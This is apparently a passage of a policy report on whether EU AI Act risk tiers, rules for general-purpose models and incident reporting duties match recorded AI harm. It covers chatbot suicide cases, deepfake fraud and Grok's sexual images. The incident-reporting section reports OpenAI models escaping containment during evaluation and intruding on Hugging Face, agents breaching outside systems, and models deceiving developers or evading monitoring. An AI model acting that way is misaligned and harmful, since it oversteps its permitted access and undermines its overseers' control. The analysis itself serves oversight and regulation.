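The number of users also affects the cost of regulation. A company can spread the expense of testing one chatbot over a billion users, while the maker of a small recruitment tool has to recover similar costs from a few hundred employers. But total harm can't be the only criterion. Anything that a billion people use will be involved in some deaths, and a regulator that looked only at totals would spend most of its time on popular products that are very safe.

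OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans. A similar number showed signs of an unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania.

These figures count people who may be in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. They can't be added up over a year, because the same person may appear in many weeks. But even if ChatGPT made things seriously worse for only one in 10,000 of those 1.5 million people, that would be 150 people a week. The true share could be far higher or lower, and nobody outside the company can check it.

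Many of these conversations happen in products not sold as companions. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey which found that 14% of US adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. The report concludes that separating companion apps from general chatbots is "not meaningful" for policy, because the risks come from the underlying models and from design features that both share. If that is right, adding "companion apps" to a list of high-risk uses would miss cases like Raine's.

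### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

The main counterargument is that someone can die after using a chatbot without the chatbot having caused the death. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a chatbot's billion users were typical of the world population, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have talked to it about their plans, and their families would find the transcripts.

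The same calculation also works against the companies. Even a 1% change in the risk to the chatbot's users would mean 900 more or 900 fewer deaths a year, depending on whether the risk rose or fell. The two effects would call for very different policies, but neither would show up in a list of news stories or lawsuits.

Studies that compare large groups of users and non-users could in principle detect such effects. JCOTS found little scientific evidence so far of a general causal link between chatbots' design and emotional harm, although a growing body of research shows a correlation. The correlation is hard to interpret because lonely and depressed people may be more likely to turn to chatbots.

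Chat logs can show that a chatbot discouraged someone from asking for help or supplied dangerous information, though they can't establish an average effect. Either is worrying whatever the statistics turn out to be, just as nobody would need a population study to object to a counsellor who did the same.

The companies' defence also fits some cases better than others. OpenAI's answer in Raine depends partly on suicidal thoughts that began years earlier. A suit filed in October 2026 concerns a 15-year-old who had no history of mental health problems, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought the case with another law firm. The suit alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If a court accepts these allegations, which are so far only one side's account, OpenAI will need a different explanation.

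### Chatbots also help people in distress

A chatbot is free or cheap and available at three in the morning, when a therapist is not. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. About 3% reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

Three percent is a lot of people if it holds across millions of users. But the students were describing their own experience, there was no comparison group, and a survey of current users leaves out anyone who quit because the app made them feel worse. The survey is about as strong as the evidence of harm from individual cases, and both are only suggestive. The same app could comfort most lonely users and be dangerous for a few who are in crisis.

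The benefits are a strong argument against banning these products, but a weaker one against the duties of the high-risk class, which would require a provider to assess the risks, test the system and monitor it, but not to withdraw it. There is a real danger, though, that a company worried about its legal position would overreact by making its chatbot end every conversation that mentions suicide, and people it had been helping would lose that help.

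### Do other laws already cover these cases?

A product in the lower tiers is still subject to ordinary law. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway was willing to examine the alleged lack of age checks without first asking whether the app was on an official list of dangerous uses. Liability law can work this way because it starts from an injury, whereas a use-based tier has to be assigned before anyone is hurt, based on the provider's description of the product.

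The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and allows claims for medically recognised damage to psychological health. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. In the United States, attorneys general are using existing consumer-protection law against OpenAI, and 16 states had passed laws specifically on chatbots by the end of July 2026.

Liability law still applies to these products outside the strict tiers. But a case can begin only after someone is hurt, and only if the family is able to sue. These cases have also produced very little public information so far. Garcia's lasted almost two years and ended in a private settlement, with no finding on whether the app caused her son's death.

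It also depends on a defendant who can pay. Oregon and other states have asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and users' private conversations in any sale of Character.AI. Families who come forward later may find little left of the company to sue.

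## Why do deepfakes and fraud fall mostly in the lower tiers?

Most deepfakes and AI-assisted scams start with ordinary software for making images, voices or text. For example, a company might sell a voice generator for audiobooks, and a customer might use it to imitate a stranger's daughter and ask for money. Use-based tiers place the product in a lower tier because its stated purpose is harmless, and the customer is the one who chooses to misuse it. Such cases make up a large part of the incident record, so coverage depends heavily on how analysts count them.

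### What the records contain

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of the incidents in its tracker are intentional, and that the most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake video. Malicious actors are the tracker's largest risk category, ahead of system failures, and most of them engage in fraud or targeted manipulation. The law firm Stephenson Harwood summarises the EU's definition of a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble something real and would falsely appear authentic.

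MIT's yearly figures show the same pattern growing stronger. The share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to incapable or unreliable systems fell. These are shares, so the number of failures may still have grown.

In a typical fraud case, a fake video shows a public figure recommending an investment. People who believe the video lose money, and it does some damage to the public figure's reputation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, with billions of impressions in the EU. It lists AI-made impersonations of public figures among the scammers' tactics but does not estimate how many of the advertisements use them.

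Sexual deepfakes mostly harm women. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites that host deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, and 46 of them were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

But "associated with" is a loose criterion. Manipulated sexual images of only eight members, all women, were online at the time. For 22 members, the researchers found pages that put a biography or portrait next to a link to a "nudifier", an app that removes the clothes from a photo. Many of the other results pointed to content that may have disappeared or never existed.

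### How the AI Act treats these uses

| Harmful use | Provider's stated purpose | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video of a celebrity selling an investment | Video generation | Provider marks the output, user discloses the deepfake |
| Phone call in a relative's cloned voice | Speech generation | Provider marks the output, user discloses the deepfake |
| Romance scam with messages from a chatbot | General assistance | Provider marks the text |
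| Sexual image of a real person | Image editing | Prohibited since 2 December 2026 if the safeguards are inadequate |

The high-risk list in Annex III includes none of the first three uses, so even a tool that a provider openly sold for fraud would not be high-risk.

The ban on harmful deceptive techniques could cover a chatbot that runs romance scams by itself. It fits less well when a person plans the deception and uses AI only to produce a face or a voice. Most advertisements with fake celebrities are probably made this way.

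### What a label can do against a fraudster

Article 50 requires providers to add machine-readable marks to the synthetic media their systems produce, so that software can detect it as artificial. It also requires deployers who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is one.

The deployer's duty to label deepfakes is almost useless against fraud, because a criminal will not add a label that exposes the deception. The law firm Covington notes that, under the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, content can be a deepfake whether or not anyone intended to deceive. The duty therefore covers satirists as well as fraudsters, though only the satirists are likely to comply. The Act also exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the text. The Commission reads that exemption narrowly, so someone who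 publicly posts a deepfake of a mayor could not rely on it.

The provider's duty is more promising because it does not depend on the fraudster's honesty. But a mark stops a fraudulent advertisement only if the fraudster uses a tool that marks its output, the mark survives cropping and re-recording, and the platform looks for the mark and acts on it. If the chances of these are 70%, 50% and 60% (invented figures), marking stops 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21% of the advertisements. A fraudster who runs an openly available model on their own computer can switch the marking off.

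The AI Act, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), requires robust marking only as far as is "technically feasible" and exempts tools that merely assist with standard editing. Providers that break the rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Machine-readable marks help less on phone calls, where the victim hears a familiar voice and has no software checking the audio. They may still help afterwards, when a bank or a court needs to know whether a recording is genuine. Labels could also make deception easier if people come to assume that anything unlabelled is real.

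Labels don't prevent the harm of sexual deepfakes, because a sexual image of a real woman can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

### The Grok images

Sexual deepfakes are the only use the EU has moved straight from the lower tiers to the prohibited class. It did so after an episode with Grok, a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. Users could reply to a photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

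On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and many users then asked for similar pictures of women and children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Not all of the 4.4 million were sexual, and three groups used different criteria to estimate the share that were.

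| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, at random | Sexualised images of anyone, including in underwear or swimwear | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The estimates are closer than they look. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) also reports that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of its images, almost the same as the newspaper's 41%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, arrived at a higher figure partly because it also counted men and children. Its arithmetic is sound, since the 12,995 sexualised images in the sample,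 a count given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, scale up to about 3.0 million out of 4.6 million.

The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could add further error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates the finding by describing the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images. The number is an estimate, and the Center also counted images of children in swimwear.

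None of these counts shows how many images depicted real people who had not consented. Many clearly did, because users posted photos of women they knew or followed, and the women objected. But the 1.8 million and 3.0 million figures are totals for all sexualised images, and the number of victims could be much smaller because one person can appear in many images.

On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. It later blocked requests to its Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing. The Grok app and website still produced sexual images in private. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one US politician were still available on Grok's website, according to a Wired investigation reported in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

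As a general chatbot, Grok would normally have been in the lower tiers, and in January 2026 even the transparency duties would not apply for another seven months. *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (OECD, 2026) records the images as an incident in the OECD's incident monitor. An entry like that counts once in any measure of coverage, the same as a single fake advertisement for face cream.

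### What the nudification ban covers

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on nudifiers. The Council added one in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported the idea, while Finland opposed adding prohibitions because they could delay the rest of the package. The European Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

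The ban, which the European Union enacted in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has two parts. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, as an older EU directive defines it. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- It intends the system to produce such material.
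- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second situation closes the loophole in use-based tiers. A company that sells a general image editor can break the ban even if it never advertises the editor for undressing people. The recitals list possible safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. Except for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

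A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. The ban probably does not apply to someone who makes such an image of a colleague and keeps it private, because personal activities are exempt. Criminal law would have to cover that case.

The new ban would not cover many of the Grok images. Its recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, such as an edit that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included such pictures in its figure of 3.0 million, so that figure cannot be used to estimate how many images the EU has now prohibited. The Commission's draft guidelines may clarify what the ban covers. They are open for consultation until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

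Supporters and critics of the ban disagreed more about the method than the harm. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy group, supported the ban because existing platform law mainly covers spreading such images rather than making them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that lawmakers had rushed the ban and bypassed Article 112, the Act's procedure for reviewing the list of prohibitions. It added that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

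### Why there is no similar ban for fraud

A sexual image of a real person who has not consented is harmful as soon as somebody shares it, and a provider can often recognise one when the system produces it. Checking consent is difficult, but a provider that is unsure can refuse every request to undress a real person in an image.

A fraudulent voice recording may be indistinguishable from a legitimate one. "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone" could be a line from a radio play, but it becomes fraud when someone uses it in a call to deceive a parent. A provider could prevent some impersonation by requiring proof that a customer may use a particular voice. But it can hardly tell from a request for a love letter whether the customer is in love or running a romance scam. A rule that required providers to "reliably prevent" fraud would therefore either be impossible to meet or stop many honest uses.

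This may justify the different treatment, but it does not make fraud less harmful. Tiers based on what providers can recognise and prevent will not necessarily match where harm occurs.

### Does deliberate abuse belong in the count?

If tracking harm means applying the heaviest duties where AI does the most recorded harm, the tiers miss the largest group of cases, deepfakes and fraud. Victims of deepfake scams lose money, and the AI Act does little for them beyond requiring a label that the scammer will leave out.

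On the other reading, it is a mistake to count deepfakes and fraud against the tiers, because high-risk duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight mainly prevent errors in systems that people use as intended. Similarly, people don't judge vehicle safety rules by how many bank robbers escape in approved cars. Fraud is already a crime, platforms have duties to limit it, and consumer law covers misleading advertisements, so if those laws work badly, the remedy is to enforce them.

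Vergnolle makes a version of this argument about Grok. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required X to assess the risks of its service. X never mentioned Grok in its three annual reports, and in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She doubts that adding new provisions is better than enforcing the old ones vigorously. The Commission's case against Meta also shows that platform law can apply to AI-assisted fraud without relying on an AI risk tier, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

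Enforcement has been slow, though. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and still had only preliminary findings in December 2026. Its investigation of X over Grok is still open. Shultz and colleagues add that EU rules apply only after the harm and rely on victims to find and report the images. They also note that the strongest duties fall on the largest platforms, while most deepfake pornography is on small sites that are often outside the EU. They want the nudification ban to cover sites that link to nudifiers and the misuse of openly available models.

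The comparison with getaway cars also assumes that the manufacturer has little influence over the crime, but that was not true of Grok. After Musk promoted the feature, the number of images rose fourteenfold within days, and it dropped when X limited access. Users' intentions cannot have changed that quickly, so much of the abuse must have depended on how easy the company made it. EU lawmakers accepted this reasoning when they made providers responsible for foreseeable sexual deepfakes. They also left criminal law in place, so both it and the product rules can apply to the same incident.

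An analyst checking whether Annex III lists the right uses can reasonably exclude crimes that no high-risk duty could have prevented. But an estimate of how much AI harm falls under preventive duties has to include them. A report should give both figures, and it should not exclude every intentional incident, because a provider's safeguards could have prevented some of them.

### Coverage without intentional incidents

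The MIT tracker's interactive chart can be filtered by intent and tier, but the published findings do not combine the two. They do allow limits on the answer. Let $q$ be the share of intentional incidents that involve strict-tier systems. Half of all incidents are intentional and the strict tiers hold 31% of the total, so coverage of the other half is:

$$\frac{0.31 - 0.5\,q}{0.5} = 0.62 - q$$

| Intentional incidents in the strict tiers ($q$) | Coverage without intentional incidents |
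|---|---|
| 0% | 62% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 12% | 50% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 31% | 31% |
| 62% | 0% |

Neither extreme is realistic, because coverage would be 62% only if strict-tier systems had caused no intentional harm, and 0% only if they had caused no accidental harm.

The June 2026 data, in which malicious actors caused 38% of incidents, allow a rough estimate. If all of those were intentional, another 12% of incidents were intentional but not classed as malicious. These probably include police forces and companies that deliberately used surveillance or scoring systems, many of which are in the strict tiers. If half of that 12% involved strict-tier systems and none of the malicious incidents did, then $q$ is 12% and coverage is 50%.

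Removing intentional incidents therefore probably raises coverage from 31% to near half. The upper limit is uncertain because the MIT figure for the share of incidents that were intentional, "about half", is rounded. The limit would be 56% if 45% of incidents were intentional and 69% if 55% were.

Deliberate abuse explains much but not all of the mismatch between tiers and recorded harm. Even at the 62% limit, 38% of the unintentional incidents involve lower-tier systems. Fraud law and platform law help little with those incidents because no criminal is behind them.

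## Do rules for general-purpose models catch what use-based tiers miss?

Rules for general-purpose models catch some of the harm that use-based tiers miss, mainly because providers of the largest models must report deaths and other serious harm whatever people were using the model for. These rules are a separate scheme within the EU AI Act that ranks models instead of uses. A company that trains a powerful language model has duties under this scheme even if every product built on the model is in the lower tiers. But lawmakers designed the heaviest duties for large-scale disasters, and most recorded harm is much more ordinary.

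### Duties for all models and extra duties for a few

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. None of these basic duties limits what a chatbot built on the model may tell a user. Providers of open-source models can skip the documentation and the information for other companies, unless the model carries systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough indicator of which models count as general-purpose. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* gives the threshold as 10^23 operations.

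Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users.

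The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before that date.

### The risks named in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary. A provider that does not sign has to comply in some other way, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Code names four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic:

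- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists examples for them to consider, such as risks to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. The table compares both lists with types of harm common in the incident databases.

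| Recorded harm | One of the four named risks? | Among the Code's further examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Scams that impersonate someone | Only if they amount to manipulation on a large scale | Partly, as false content |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot conversations that encourage self-harm | No | Yes, as a risk to public mental health |
| Unfair scoring of applicants | No | Yes, as discrimination |
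| Wrong answers about voting | No, unless somebody intends to mislead voters | Yes, as a risk to democratic processes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, if large and sophisticated | Partly, as a risk to critical infrastructure |

The Code is narrower than the third column makes it look. A provider must manage one of the further examples only if it concludes that the risk is systemic for its own model. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

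Most fraud doesn't meet the requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities, because a scammer can clone a voice or write a love letter with a fairly modest model. Emotional dependence is harder to classify. It can affect a very large number of people, but people also became attached to much weaker chatbots, so a provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models.

The Code is more demanding about how companies organise themselves. Its eighth commitment requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for assigning them. Clear responsibilities could improve a company's handling of any risk, but the commitment applies only to risks the company has already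 classed as systemic.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

For a standard language model, a common approximation of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The models in the table are invented.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the US states' 10^26? |
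|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | No | No |
| 70 billion | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 500 billion | 10 trillion | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The 8-billion-parameter model could easily power a companion app, yet it falls below even the 10^23 indicator for a general-purpose model.

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier models", which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold now misses some of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

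The state laws still apply to Anthropic, because a developer that has trained one frontier model keeps its general duties, such as having a safety framework. But the duties to publish a report on a new model and to notify the state of a "critical safety incident" apply only to frontier models. If a Claude model below the threshold were involved in such an incident, Anthropic might not have to report it.

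The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers more of these models, but Kaplan's statement alone does not show how many Claude models exceed 10^25.

A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If developers need $g$ times less compute each year for the same capability, a model that took $C_0$ operations to train can be matched $t$ years later with

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

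Suppose $g$ is 3. A capability that once took 10^25 operations takes about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years, so a developer could reach it while staying well below the EU's threshold. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, which makes this a serious weakness in the threshold.

Compute still has practical advantages. A provider can estimate it before training begins, and it is much harder to dispute than a safety test score. It also works reasonably well as a first filter if regulators adjust the threshold or designate individual models that fall below it.

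Outsiders can't easily check how much compute a model used. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

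For everyday harm, the larger problem is that compute measures what a model might be capable of, but is a poor guide to how many people use it or for what. The Commission's power to designate models partly fixes this. It can consider the number of users, so it could put a very popular but fairly small model in the systemic-risk class.

### Two duties to report serious incidents

The Act requires incident reports from providers of high-risk systems under Article 73 and from providers of systemic-risk models under Article 55. Both articles use the term "serious incident", which covers harm to people's lives or health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment. The definition quoted in the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* includes incidents that lead to such harm only indirectly. The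 two requirements differ mainly in who must report and how quickly.

| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
| Who receives the report | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline in the Act | 15 days at most | "Without undue delay" |
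| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days under the Code |
| Cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days under the Code |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days under the Code |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days under the Code |

Under Article 73, a provider can start with an incomplete report, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the incident's cause. In its reporting template for systemic-risk models, the Commission makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

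The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious incident reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. But under the draft, violations of fundamental rights are reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A recruitment tool that discriminates systematically would qualify, but a single unfair rejection probably would not, so someone would have to notice the pattern before it could be reported.

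Article 73 also has little to apply to yet, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, systemic-risk models are the main source of incident reports under the Act.

### Was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Whether it had to is disputed, partly because of which models were involved and partly because the incident caused little measurable harm.

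The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a supposedly contained test affects real systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers have argued the exemption puts model testing out of the Act's reach.

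OpenAI's technical report gives the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that the company used only internally. This helps the argument for an exemption, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The Act's recitals give this view some support. They suggest that a model used only inside a company can count as being on the market, unless its use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights.

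OpenAI may have had to report the incident anyway, because one of the other models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI therefore had a duty to report serious incidents. That would settle the exemption question if the duty also covers a released model's use in the laboratory, but a lawyer could object that OpenAI was using the model for research at the time.

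The harm is also difficult to classify. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the incident arguably caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody was injured, and no customer data left Hugging Face. The Commission says in its guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

However, OpenAI had signed the full Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, so it can hardly argue that a breach is never serious.

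The OECD's incident monitor is less strict than the Act, which counts a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the event as a disruption of critical infrastructure, and therefore as an incident. That assessment, which a language model wrote, would not establish that the event qualifies under the Act.

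Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. This seems right because the strongest grounds for reporting it depend on facts that could easily have been different.

| Change in the facts | Why the provider might not have to report |
|---|---|
| Only unreleased models take part | The research exemption might apply |
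| The provider has not signed the Code | The wider reading of "serious" is not binding |
| The model behaves in unintended ways but nobody can show harm | None of the listed harms has occurred |
| Somebody stops the model just before it causes harm | The definition excludes near misses |

Something close to the third case has already happened. OpenAI filed another report with the EU over an incident at a German wiki, though nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that such an event has no obvious reporting deadline. A less cooperative company could have waited or not reported it at all.

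### Would US state laws have required a report?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting rules for frontier models, but the New York and Illinois rules don't take effect until the start of 2027.

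All three states define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

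Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face incident met every part of the fourth category, and consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to show. They also object that a company may need an investigation to learn whether its model was deceptive, even though reporting is meant to produce that kind of information. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

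When companies must report incidents, the deadlines are fairly short. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the other two states will allow 72 hours. Companies can be much slower without a legal duty. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal.

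### The Commission's information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the models' use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

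Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. In November, the Commission asked both for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

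If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, order specific measures, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules.

The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. The requests for information partly support her view, since they show that the Commission can demand answers even when the duty to report an incident is unclear. But the AI Office knew what to ask about only because companies had already disclosed the incidents. GovAI also points out that EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor that developers share the lessons with each other. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during testing.

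### What the model rules add for everyday harm

Suppose someone in the EU dies after long conversations with a general chatbot built on a systemic-risk model. Article 73 would not require a report, because the chatbot is in the lower use-based tiers. Article 55 improves on this because it could apply, since a death is a serious incident whatever the person was using the chatbot for. Under the Code, a provider has to report within ten days if it establishes, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the death.

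A provider that denies any causal link, as OpenAI does in one of the US lawsuits over chatbot deaths, could argue that it does not suspect one. The provider may also never hear of a death, especially if another company runs the app and holds the conversations. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models, but Article 55 does not require those companies to use it. The public may not learn of the death from the reports either, because the Act does not require anyone to publish them.

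The model rules do much less about deepfakes and fraud. Many image and voice generators take far less compute to train than the largest language models, so their providers have no duties under Article 55. Even if a scammer uses a systemic-risk model, a victim who loses a few thousand euros may not have suffered "serious harm to property". A provider that sees each fake advertisement separately might never report any of them, even if the total losses are very large.

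The effect on coverage depends on what counts as a heavy duty. In the invented example of 50 incidents, systems in the strict tiers accounted for 15 and three general chatbots for another 20. If all three chatbots run on systemic-risk models, providers with heavy duties of some kind are involved in 35 incidents, or 70%. But if only 2 of the 20 chatbot incidents concern a risk that the provider has classed as systemic, the duty to assess and reduce risks covers 17 incidents, or 34%, barely more than the 30% that the strict tiers cover alone. Nobody can calculate the real figures from the main incident databases, because they do not record training compute.

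The Commission could narrow this gap without changing the law. It has already asked developers how they monitor the use of released models, and it could ask specifically about users in crisis or about emotional dependence. In November 2026, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its advice, according to Uuk.

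## Do tiers in medicine, road transport and banking match recorded harm?

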